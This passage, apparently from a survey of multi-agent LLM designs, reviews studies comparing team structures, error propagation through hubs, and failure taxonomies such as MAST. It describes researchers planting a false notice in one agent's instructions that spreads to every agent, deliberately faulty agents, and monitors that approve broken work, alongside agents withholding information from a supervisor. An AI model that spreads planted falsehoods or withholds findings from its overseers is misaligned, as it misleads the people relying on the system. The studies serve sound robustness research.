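A system can also keep revising its plan without getting closer to a result. Suppose the second company's revenue figure is on a blocked website. The planner might send one worker there, reassign the step to another, change the instructions and return to the original worker. Each plan differs from the one before it, so a simple check for repeated actions might not detect the loop.

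Kaer gives its planner the history of earlier repairs and a count of past failures on the step. It also has a repair budget, which limits the number of failures in each task for which the orchestrator may request a new plan. The Verify-Backtrack Loop limits how many times it can retry, add a prerequisite or return to a parent goal, and it limits the total number of actions. It also refuses to add the same prerequisite to a goal twice. Every operation counts against at least one of these limits, so the run must eventually stop.

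These limits guarantee that the process ends, but it can still waste many actions first. Each diagnosis in the Verify-Backtrack Loop follows two failures in a row, and a goal can have eight retries. If the model keeps misdiagnosing a permanent fault as temporary, one goal could use 16 of the 40 actions allowed on an ordinary AppWorld task.

A limit can also trigger a larger repair instead of ending the run. Magentic-One makes a new plan when its stall counter reaches the limit, while Cursor's early design started fresh at every cycle, whether or not the agents had stalled.

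When the allowance runs out, the system needs a rule for what to return. Magentic-One gives its best guess, while Kaer ends the task without an output. For the revenue report, returning nothing is better than returning a page with an impossible market share. But one of Kaer's test tasks is to collect the prices of 30 products from a shop that limits how fast it answers, and a user would probably rather have 28 prices and a note about the missing two than nothing.

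## Experiments that compare structures under equal conditions

Most comparisons so far come from a system's own designers, who usually changed several things at once, so a better score could come from the structure, the prompts, the tools or more computation. Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, tried to isolate the effect of structure. They released their study in December 2025 and later extended it from four benchmarks to six.

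They compared five structures:

- A single agent takes up to ten steps.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a central team, an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds.
- In a debating team, three agents exchange arguments for three rounds and try to agree.
- In a hybrid team, workers report to an orchestrator but can also message each other.

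A configuration is one model in one structure on one benchmark. Nine models, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, ran on four of the benchmarks. Eight ran on the other two, because Anthropic had retired one of its models by then. This makes 260 configurations.

All structures had the same tools and task prompts, and the researchers matched their reasoning budgets at an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. Other conditions were less equal. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a central team took 27.7, so the single agent had about 670 reasoning tokens per turn and the team about 170. The two succeeded almost equally often overall, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, which suggests that the team used far more tokens in total.

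### Gains on finance and losses on planning

The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and how much two of the team structures changed that score.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Central team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
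| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |

Central coordination raised the finance score from 34.9% to 63.1% and cut the planning score from 56.8% to 28.2%. Debating teams did better than centrally coordinated ones on web research (a relative change of +9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Averaged over all benchmarks and team structures, using a team lowered scores by 0.3% in relative terms.

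The traces help explain the contrast. In the finance tasks, one worker could study news and regulation, another the company's filings, and a third the effect on its operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to explore these topics one after another and covered less material.

In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one worker to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the crafting needed a worker, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could see the inventory. The team spent its budget on unnecessary messages.

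In the revenue report, the three look-ups are separate, but the total, the market share and the page have to be produced in order. Giving each of those later steps to a different worker would add hand-overs without saving time.

Kim and colleagues also estimate how coordination grows with team size. Their fitted curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, and they conclude that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. But when they varied team size directly, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, so the limit depends on the model and the structure.

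### Do teams stop helping at 45%?

The study's best-known finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. It comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. With the other terms left out, the effect of adding agents is:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 · *P*

Here *P* is the single agent's score on a scale where 0 is the study's average. The effect reaches zero when *P* is 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the formula predicts that adding agents lowers the score. This is plausible, since a strong agent leaves fewer errors for others to correct while the overhead of messages stays the same.

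The evidence for this exact threshold is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The second number is not statistically significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for similarities between results from the same benchmark, although it is without that correction (p = 0.004). Kim and colleagues still call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but the term that remains significant after the correction is the single agent's score by itself, which shows only that scores tend to be higher where a single agent does well.

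They also tested the rule on 16 pairs of models and benchmarks, and in 15 it correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. Each pair had only 20 tasks, and a score from so few tasks can easily be off by 20 points. Chance also favours the rule, because a lucky run by the single agent raises its score and lowers the team's apparent gain, even if the team is equally useful for every pair.

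The full formula is better at ranking structures than at predicting scores. It picked the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations but accounted for only about 37% of the variation in scores.

Results from newer models give the rule some support. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The model closest to the threshold gained least, as the rule predicts. The formula was less successful at choosing a structure. It ranked the hybrid team first for all three models, but a central or debating team scored highest each time.

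In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule in about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and a policy adviser. Yang and Shi limited the number of tokens the team could write, based on what a single agent had used. They ran six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across the four models in their main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 points lower than the single agent. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, it at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

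The team also had a serious fault in that its orchestrator planned without seeing the definitions of the database tools. About three quarters of the orchestrator's orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi prepared a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. Their result is therefore good evidence that a team does not always improve on a weak single agent, but weaker evidence about well-built teams.

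Larger teams may also need a minimum level of model ability to be useful. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares a single agent with teams of up to seven agents on command-line tasks. Larger systems were more accurate only when the underlying model was capable enough, and accuracy peaked at a middle level of complexity.

None of these experiments ran all five structures on the strongest models of late 2026. A single agent may now score well above the threshold on a benchmark that was difficult for one in 2025, so builders would need to measure a new single-agent baseline before applying the rule.

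### What the 17-fold error figure measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not measure how many more wrong answers the teams gave.

A separate measure compares how often the team and the single agent fail:

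task-level factor = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

A value below 1 means the team failed less often. For central coordination, the factor is 0.57 (0.369/0.651) on finance and 1.66 (0.718/0.432) on planning. The table gives both measures, with the task-level factors calculated from the study's success rates.

| Structure | From traces | All tasks | Finance | Planning |
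|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 | 0.69 | 1.92 |
| Debating | 7.8 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 1.51 |
| Central | 4.4 | 1.01 | 0.57 | 1.66 |

Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than these overall figures. A 17-fold increase in failed tasks would be impossible because single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so a team that failed every task would have a factor of only 1.87.

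The trace figures are also of little help in judging which structure suits a task, because the researchers used one value per structure for every benchmark. The central team's figure is 4.4 both on finance, where it did best, and on planning, where it halved the score. In the regression, trace-level error amplification had no detectable effect of its own on performance once the other measures were included (p = 0.658), though it had a small interaction with the single agent's score.

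### How an error spreads through a hub

In a central team, every worker's result passes through the orchestrator, or hub. This gives the hub a chance to stop an error, but also lets it pass one on to everybody. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this much like the spread of an infection. For each agent *i*, they track the probability *s* that it has accepted a particular false statement by round *t*:

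*sᵢ(t+1)* = (1 − δ) · *sᵢ(t)* + (1 − *sᵢ(t)*) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · *sⱼ(t)*)]

The first part covers agents that already believe the statement, each of which drops it with probability δ. The second covers agents that do not yet believe it. The product runs over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads, and β is the probability that reading a false statement leads an agent to rely on it. An agent is more likely to adopt a false statement if it reads it from several agents.

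While few agents believe the statement, it tends to spread if:

β · ρ > δ

ρ measures how strongly the connections reinforce one another. It is √*n* for a hub that exchanges messages with *n* workers, and *n* − 1 for *n* agents that all read each other's messages. A hub with nine workers therefore has a ρ of 3, while ten agents in open discussion have a ρ of 9. In a strict one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the condition does not indicate a risk even though an error can still pass from one end to the other.

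For teams with a hub, the best fit was β = 0.67 and δ = 0. Once the hub believes the falsehood, each worker has a 67% chance of accepting it each round and no chance of dropping it. After three rounds, about 4% of workers would still not have accepted it.

To test this, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions. In five of six common frameworks, the notice eventually reached every agent, even where some agents were assigned to review the work. The test was demanding because agents normally treat their instructions as trustworthy.

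They then changed where the error started in the two frameworks that use a hub.

| Framework | Agents affected when the error starts at the hub | When it starts at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

The fitted model does not fully explain the low figures for workers. If a worker could pass an error up to the hub as easily as the hub passes errors down, and no agent ever dropped the error, the whole team would still accept it, only later. The hubs must have rejected or ignored most of the workers' errors.

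Xie and colleagues also argue that correction takes more effort the later it happens. The team had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of affected work before an intervention at step 2 and 3.9 rounds before one at step 6. Later interventions therefore leave more work to check, which follows almost automatically from waiting longer. These figures do not measure whether agents become harder to correct.

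### When a hub stops an error

Two experiments that deliberately introduced faults seem to give conflicting results about hierarchies. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, either by rewriting the agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors or by altering its messages directly. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

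Hierarchical systems lost 5.5% of their performance on average, flat ones 10.5% and linear ones, including MetaGPT, 23.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' smaller loss to the agent at the top. In one system, for example, two agents argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. If one of the two makes a mistake, the judge still has the other's answer.

In the linear systems, only the faulty agent wrote the code, so no other agent could offer an alternative. The difference may therefore come from having two answers to the same question rather than from the hierarchy itself. Only two systems represented each structure, so other features of their design could matter too.

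Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found a different ranking with newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash. In more than 29,000 runs, they made messages between agents arrive late, incomplete, outdated or altered, or not at all. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of the faulty runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

The hierarchy in this experiment had a supervisor and only one worker, so the supervisor had nothing to compare the worker's report with. The flat team had an extra link that sent a copy of the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the final decision, which could use the copy when the usual message went missing. The faults the researchers introduced did not affect this copy, so the design almost guaranteed the flat team an advantage. When the fault occurred before the evidence existed, the flat team did less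 than one percentage point better.

Whether the hub has redundant information therefore explains both results. A hub can stop a worker's error if it has another source for the same fact, such as a second worker's answer, the original document or a test. It passes the error on if it has only that worker's report, and it also passes on its own mistakes.

Having several workers does not by itself provide that second source. In the revenue report, each of the three workers looks up a different company. If one copies a yen figure as dollars, nothing in the other two workers' results contradicts it.

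The error rates in Kim and colleagues' traces fit this account. Central coordination reduced the rate of omitting earlier information from 15.8–25.2% for single agents to 8.3%. Numerical errors fell much less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. An orchestrator may notice that a report lacks something it asked for, but wrong numbers are usually hard to distinguish from right ones.

Errors by the agent giving instructions also seem to do more damage than errors by the agent following them. MetaGPT solved 22.0% of the programming problems when Huang and colleagues made its Product Manager faulty, compared with 26.8% when they made its programmer faulty. The difference is only about eight problems out of 164, though another system showed a similar one.

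A linear structure can recover from much of this damage if its agents are allowed to question earlier steps. Self-collaboration, a linear team of an analyst, a programmer and a tester, normally scored 76.2% on the programming problems, but only 43.3% with a faulty programmer. Huang and colleagues then told every agent to challenge the work it received and added an inspector that corrected messages, without changing the order of work. The score rose to 75.0%.

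### Which role needs the stronger model

Cursor reported good results from strong planners with cheaper workers, while Kim and colleagues found some evidence for pairing weaker planners with stronger workers. They tested a strong and a weak model from the same company in the two roles of a centralized team on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Models | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers |
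|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

Strong workers did better each time, but by only two to five tasks out of 100. With the strong model in both roles, GPT-5 scored 34% and Gemini 37%, so mixing models made those teams much worse. The paper gives two different scores for the team using only Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43% and 32%, so it is unclear whether mixing helped there.

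Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, suggest that the answer depends on the task. They tested weak and strong models as planner and worker on five benchmarks. On questions about financial documents, two open models of different sizes scored as follows:

| | Small worker | Large worker |
|---|---|---|
| Small planner | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Large planner | 20.0% | 57.3% |

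To measure how much each role matters, they averaged the effect of upgrading it over both versions of the other role:

planner upgrade = ½ · [(20.0 − 28.7) + (57.3 − 60.0)] = −5.7 points

worker upgrade = ½ · [(60.0 − 28.7) + (57.3 − 20.0)] = +34.3 points

The hard part was evidently finding the right passage and extracting the figure, and a larger planner did not help. The worker also mattered more in mathematics and in tasks with many different tools. The planner mattered more for clinical records, where the main difficulty was choosing the right database request. Upgrading the planner on that task added 29.0 points, while upgrading the worker added only 3.0.

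In software repair, a larger open model added 20.0 points as planner and nothing as worker. This may partly explain why Cursor's experience differs from Kim and colleagues' result, since Cursor builds software and their test involved web research. Stronger commercial models, however, helped with software in both roles, adding 25.3 points as planner and 22.6 as worker.

The worker typically cost about six times as much as the planner because it had to read long results from its tools, which is a separate reason to choose a cheaper worker. On olympiad mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 with a much smaller open model as its worker scored 80.6% at a twelfth of the cost of using Opus for both roles. Mathematics was one of the areas where the worker mattered more, so a worker can be important to the result without being the most expensive model.

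Jiang and colleagues also added a verifier that reviewed the plan before work began. On the benchmark with many tools, they kept the same worker throughout.

| Planner | No verifier | GLM-5.1 as verifier | GPT-5.4 as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4, the better planner, helped most when it reviewed GLM-5.1's plans, while GLM-5.1 made GPT-5.4's plans worse. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth adding only if it could plan better than the planner, although GLM-5.1 also gained 4.6 points from reviewing its own plans. Their conclusion applies only to verifiers that read a plan. A monitor that runs a test also has the result as evidence, so it may not need to be the better planner.

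### One strong agent or a team

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) make a theoretical case for a single agent, which is that messages lose information. They base it on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. A message is made from what its sender knows, so it cannot contain more information about the answer than the sender had. An agent that has all the evidence and can use all of it therefore gains no information by dividing the work.

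Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require combining several facts, giving single agents and teams equal numbers of thinking tokens. Single agents matched or beat the teams. However, the argument depends on the single agent using its context perfectly, which real models do not do when the context is long. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly or when the team can use more compute.

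Many published gains come from using more computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviews nine studies and separates comparisons with a single answer from comparisons with the most common of several answers by the same model. Among the cases that allowed both comparisons, teams beat the single answer in 123, but in 53 of those they no longer led when compared with the most common answer. Across comparisons of this second kind, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average.

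In one of these studies, the choice of baseline reversed the result. A model answering once scored 67.0% on average, and five agents that debated scored 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But taking the most common of the five agents' first answers gave 74.7%, so the discussion had lowered the score by about 3 points.

Five answers are also much cheaper than a debate among five agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate answers would use as many tokens as a debate with *K* agents and *T* rounds:

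equivalent answers = *K* · *T* + (*T* − 1) · *K* · (*K* − 1) · *r*

The first term counts the calls to the model, and the second counts the messages that agents read from each other. The number *r* is the share of a call's tokens that the answer takes up. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt (*r* = 0.5), a debate uses as many tokens as generating 10 + 10 = 20 separate answers.

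Teams should have an advantage when each agent holds different evidence, because only then can their messages add information. But the agents also have to share and interpret the evidence correctly. In a test where agents held different evidence, debating agents using one open model did worse than guessing at random among the four possible answers.

Defenders of teams can argue that equal budgets test them under the wrong conditions. Kim and colleagues' tasks averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so they were tiny compared with Cursor's projects, which lasted days and could overfill one agent's context. Token counts also don't measure speed, which is often the reason to run agents in parallel, and a builder who needs an answer in ten minutes may be willing to pay for three workers.

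A single agent may also fail to benefit from a larger budget. The single agent in the EvoMAS comparison did no better on software repairs with a much larger budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds a similar limit in four agent systems given between 100,000 and 100 million tokens. At small budgets, some gained more from continuing one session than from starting separate ones, but at the largest budgets, separate sessions produced larger gains.

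This is a strong argument for parallel attempts, but not necessarily for agents that communicate. Separate sessions need only a way to choose the best result, whereas an orchestrator adds plans, instructions and reports. The extra work makes most sense when a task divides into different pieces, as in Kim and colleagues' finance tasks, or no longer fits in one agent's context.

Equal-budget experiments have not yet covered projects of that size. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of organisations of agents, describes a run by a leading AI company in which people chose the problem for each group of agents, moved agents between problems and passed ideas from one group to another. Nobody attempted the work with a single agent, so the run's success cannot show how much the team contributed.

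## Failures that each design leaves uncorrected

Success rates show how often a structure fails, but researchers have to read its traces to learn how it fails. Most of this work builds on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Berkeley. It produced MAST, the list of 14 failure types that Jha and colleagues later applied to single agents. An April 2025 version of the study covered about 200 traces, and the October version covers 1,642.

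The traces come from seven systems. The April version gives success rates for six of them, with agents running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.

| System | Structure | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 | A framework for building agent teams | Olympiad problems | 59.0% |
| MetaGPT | Fixed sequence of roles | Writing programs | 40.0% |
| Magentic-One | Orchestrator with four workers | GAIA questions | 38.0% |
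| ChatDev | Fixed phases, with agents in dialogue | Writing programs | 33.3% |
| HyperAgent | Planner directing three specialists | Software repair | 25.3% |
| AppWorld | Supervisor directing one agent per app | Tasks across several apps | 13.3% |

The seventh, OpenManus, is a hierarchy for general tasks. Only MetaGPT and ChatDev worked on the same tasks, so the other rates cannot be compared with each other.

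### How people and a model labelled the traces

In the study by Cemri and colleagues, annotators read more than 150 traces from five of the systems without a preset list of failures. They described what went wrong in their own words and grouped similar descriptions until new traces showed no new kinds of failure. This took each annotator over 20 hours because the traces averaged more than 15,000 lines.

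Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately to test whether the definitions were clear. The study measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures agreement beyond what guessing would produce. If two people agree on 94% of labels and would agree on 50% by guessing, κ is (0.94 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.88. In the first round, on five traces, the annotators' κ was 0.24. They rewrote, split and merged the definitions, labeled other traces, and eventually reached 0.88. People can therefore apply the list consistently, but these three annotators had argued over every definition, and a newcomer with only the written list might apply it less consistently.

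OpenAI's o1, given definitions of the failure types, labelled most of the 1,642 traces because labelling them all by hand would have taken too long. Its labels agreed with the experts' at κ = 0.77, and at κ = 0.79 on Magentic-One and OpenManus, which were not used to develop the list of failure types. This agreement is good enough for comparing broad groups of failures. It is a weaker basis for judging small differences between systems, particularly if o1 detects some kinds of error more reliably in one system's logs than in another's.

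### The commonest failures

The 14 failure types fall into three groups. The percentages are shares of all labelled failures, and one run can contribute several.

| Group | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Verification | 21.3% | 23.5% |

The three groups kept the same order as the collection grew. But another diagram in the April version, apparently from an earlier count, puts system design at 37.2% and the other two groups at 31.4% each. The shares depend on which systems and tasks are in the collection.

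Nine of the 14 types made up 92% of the failures in the April version. The examples below apply each one to the revenue report.

| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a step | 17.1% | A worker opens the same blocked page again and again |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 14.0% | An agent writes that a figure is in yen, then adds it to the dollar figures unconverted |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 11.7% | Two companies have similar names, and the worker picks one without asking |
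| Disobeying the task | 11.0% | The user wants revenue, and the page gives profit |
| Not recognising when to stop | 9.8% | The page is finished, but the agents go on exchanging improvements |
| Stopping too early | 7.8% | The team hands over the page with the third company missing |
| Drifting off the task | 7.2% | The writer turns the page into a history of the three companies |
| Checking too little or not at all | 6.8% | The monitor counts three figures but never opens the filings |
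| Checking wrongly | 6.7% | The monitor compares a figure with last year's filing and approves it |

The paper gives two examples of such failures. ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed its reviews because the code compiled, although nobody had checked it against the rules of chess. In an AppWorld run, the agent for the phone app found out that the login name had to be in a particular format but did not tell the supervisor. The supervisor did not ask, and the login attempts kept failing.

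The second example is plainly a failure between agents, and such failures were rare. Withholding information accounted for 1.7% of the failures and ignoring another agent's input for 0.2%. Most of the common types can also happen to an agent working alone, which can repeat a step, stop too early or contradict its own reasoning. Jha and colleagues found wrong verification in most failed runs by single agents.

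Later papers often cite the MAST study as evidence that coordination is to blame. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination "rather than from base-model limitations". The 79% is the sum of MAST's first two groups, which describe what went wrong in a run but don't establish whether the model or the coordination caused it. For example, a model that loses track of what it has done will repeat steps, and MAST classifies the repetition as a system design failure. Separating the two causes would require running the same tasks with a single agent and with a stronger model. The paper also describes failure rates of 41% to 87% as rates "in production", but they are the benchmark results in the first table.

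### Different systems fail in different ways

AppWorld's runs tended to stop too early. Its supervisor directs the other agents without a fixed sequence, so no last step marks the end of the work and the supervisor has to judge when every part is done.

OpenManus and HyperAgent tended to repeat steps, even though both are hierarchies with a planner in charge. The planner also has to be prompted to check for repetition. Magentic-One's progress ledger does this, yet repetition was still the most common problem in its designers' analysis of the logs.

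MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups, which supports its designers' claim that structured documents keep agents on the task better than dialogue does. But it had 1.56 times as many verification failures.

It would be easy to conclude that MetaGPT has the worse monitor, but a run has to produce something before a monitor can wrongly approve it. Suppose each system makes 100 runs, and 48 of ChatDev's break down before the final check. If 60% fewer of MetaGPT's break down, that is about 19 runs. ChatDev then has 52 programs to check and MetaGPT has 81. If both monitors go wrong equally often, the ratio of their verification failures is:

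81 / 52 ≈ 1.56

This does not establish that the two monitors are equally good, because the 48 is invented and many early failures do not end a run. In the other direction, a system that makes fewer early mistakes gives its monitor fewer to miss. Settling the question would require each monitor's approval rate for the faulty programs it received, which cannot be calculated from a count of failures per system.

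MetaGPT's checking is still suspect because the Engineer writes tests for its own code and no agent compares the finished program with the user's request. The success rates are consistent with this. MetaGPT avoided most of ChatDev's early failures but solved only 40.0% of the tasks, compared with ChatDev's 33.3%, a gap of about two programs if each system had some 30 tasks. Many of the MetaGPT runs that avoided early failure therefore seem to have failed later. MetaGPT's designers reported a much larger lead over ChatDev, but they graded how well programs ran and corrected some by hand.

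### Two repairs to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues used their labels to choose two changes to ChatDev, then ran it again on 32 programming tasks.

The first change was to the role instructions. In some runs, the product officer had ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had covered all the requirements, so the new instructions allowed only the senior agent in a pair to close a conversation. They also required the reviewers to look for cases specific to the task. The second change let ChatDev, which normally moves forward through its phases, loop back to earlier ones. The new version ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed that the reviewers' objections had been met or when it reached a limit on rounds.

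| Version of ChatDev | Solved | Programs out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 8 |
| New role instructions | 34.4% | 11 |
| New order of work | 40.6% | 13 |

The gains are 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points, or three and five programs. Treating the runs as independent samples gives a standard error of about 12 points for the larger difference, so chance could explain it. ChatDev's original version also scored 33.3% on programming tasks in the April paper, almost as high as the version with new instructions.

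Still, adding a route back produced the larger gain. One would expect this, since a route back lets the team act on an objection, whereas better instructions only make an objection more likely. MetaGPT's Engineer has no such route to the Architect. Even the version with the route back failed on 19 of the 32 tasks, which is why Cemri and colleagues conclude that simple fixes are not enough.

"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" also conjectures that better models will not be enough to prevent these failures. It cites research on human organisations, which finds that capable people can still fail catastrophically in a badly structured organisation, while good design keeps some high-risk organisations reliable. The analogy is reasonable for a mistaken specification, since a stronger worker will carry out the wrong instructions more competently. It is less convincing for repeated steps or early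 stopping. Anthropic removed several parts of its software-building system within months because newer models no longer needed them. The agents in the Berkeley data ran on models that are now several generations old, so the paper's list of failures is still more useful than its percentages.

### Failures the Berkeley list does not fit

MAST is based on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that answer to different people and keep their own private records. Some of their failures have no counterpart in MAST, such as when one agent never discovers that another has the capability it needs. Other failures become more severe, including failing to ask for clarification and distorting the scope of a task when delegating it.

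The same paper argues that three MAST failure types need a shared process and disappear when each agent holds its own context: losing the conversation history, resetting the conversation and repeating steps. This seems too strong for repetition, because an agent with a private context can still repeat its own actions, as Aghzal and colleagues found when they tested web agents. A private context also removes the shared record in which other agents could notice the repetition.

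Of the designs covered here, Smallville is the closest to this kind of team, because its agents keep separate memories. Four agents invited to Isabella's party liked the idea but never planned to go, a failure that would be hard to place in a list of failures written for teams with an orchestrator.

When a system designs its own team, a failure profile from one run may describe that team rather than the method. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies MAST to adaptive systems, which learn how their agents should work together. The same method can produce a different structure each time it is trained, so the study trained and tested every setting three times. AutoAgents is not trained this way, but it creates a new team for each request, so its failures probably vary even more from task to task.

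### Debates that do not recover

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when agents discuss an answer. Groups of three, five or seven agents, running on open models, either wrote code or answered questions in fields such as finance, medicine and ethics. In the question-answering tasks, each agent first answered alone, then read the others' answers and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round.

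Language models labelled these failed debates, and three annotators checked a random sample of 200. When the annotators described the problems without seeing the list of labels, 93.4% of the problems they found matched one of the detailed labels on the list.

The study's main finding is that failures to recover appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. This is partly a result of the selection, because a debate that runs for several rounds and still ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. The comparison with 500 successful debates, which excludes the coding tasks and adjusts for the mix of subjects, is more informative.

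| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure to recover or correct | 37% | 94% |
| Faulty agreement or decision | 51% | 93% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong reading of the question | 8% | 60% |

Successful groups made as many reasoning mistakes as failed ones, and 91.2% of successful debates contained at least one error, so the presence of an error is a poor predictor of whether a run will fail. The sizes of the other differences between successful and failed groups are less certain, because the two sets of debates were labelled differently. The model that labelled successful debates did not know how they had ended, while the procedure for failed debates started from the fact that they had failed, which could bias it towards finding a reason.

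The record of how answers changed does not depend on such labels. In 40.6% of debates, the first majority was wrong and the final answer stayed wrong, while in 20.7% the group recovered. Groups went from a correct majority to a wrong final answer in only 3.6% of debates. A correct minority changed the result in 5.8% and failed to in 13.5%. The exception was medical questions, where the agents could consult textbooks and wrong majorities recovered more often than not.

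New errors peaked in the second round, when agents first read each other's answers. Checking the evidence would therefore be most useful just before or after that exchange, while the group still has more than one answer to compare.

Pitre and colleagues also compared debates on the same questions that differed in only one feature:

- Giving agents access to retrieved evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that combine several facts.
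- Going from three agents to seven had no significant effect on how often groups failed. They made fewer errors in reasoning but more often overruled a correct minority.
- Adding a supervisor reduced switching back and forth between answers, but not the overall failure rate.
- Assigning explicit roles, such as sceptic or verifier, had no detectable effect.

Evidence made far more difference than structure, which agrees with the earlier finding that a hub stops an error only if it has a second source. The result on roles applies more narrowly, because all the agents in a debate work on the same question and roles such as "sceptic" and "verifier" overlap heavily. In MetaGPT, the Architect and the Engineer produce different things. The study also did not cover teams that work through files over a long period.

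### Can the structure predict the failure?

If each structure had its own typical failure, a builder could choose a design by deciding which errors are tolerable. To test this idea, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov wrote down a prediction for each of five structures, then had each one forecast 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools, and all the events happened after the model's training data ended.

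They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is high if, say, events given a 70% chance happen only half the time. Discrimination is high if the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Two structures could have the same total score and fail in different ways, one through overconfidence and the other through vagueness.

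| Structure | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of three stages | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Three independent agents, averaged | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Agents that continue until they agree | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

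Market prices a day before each event scored 0.152, so no structure beat them.

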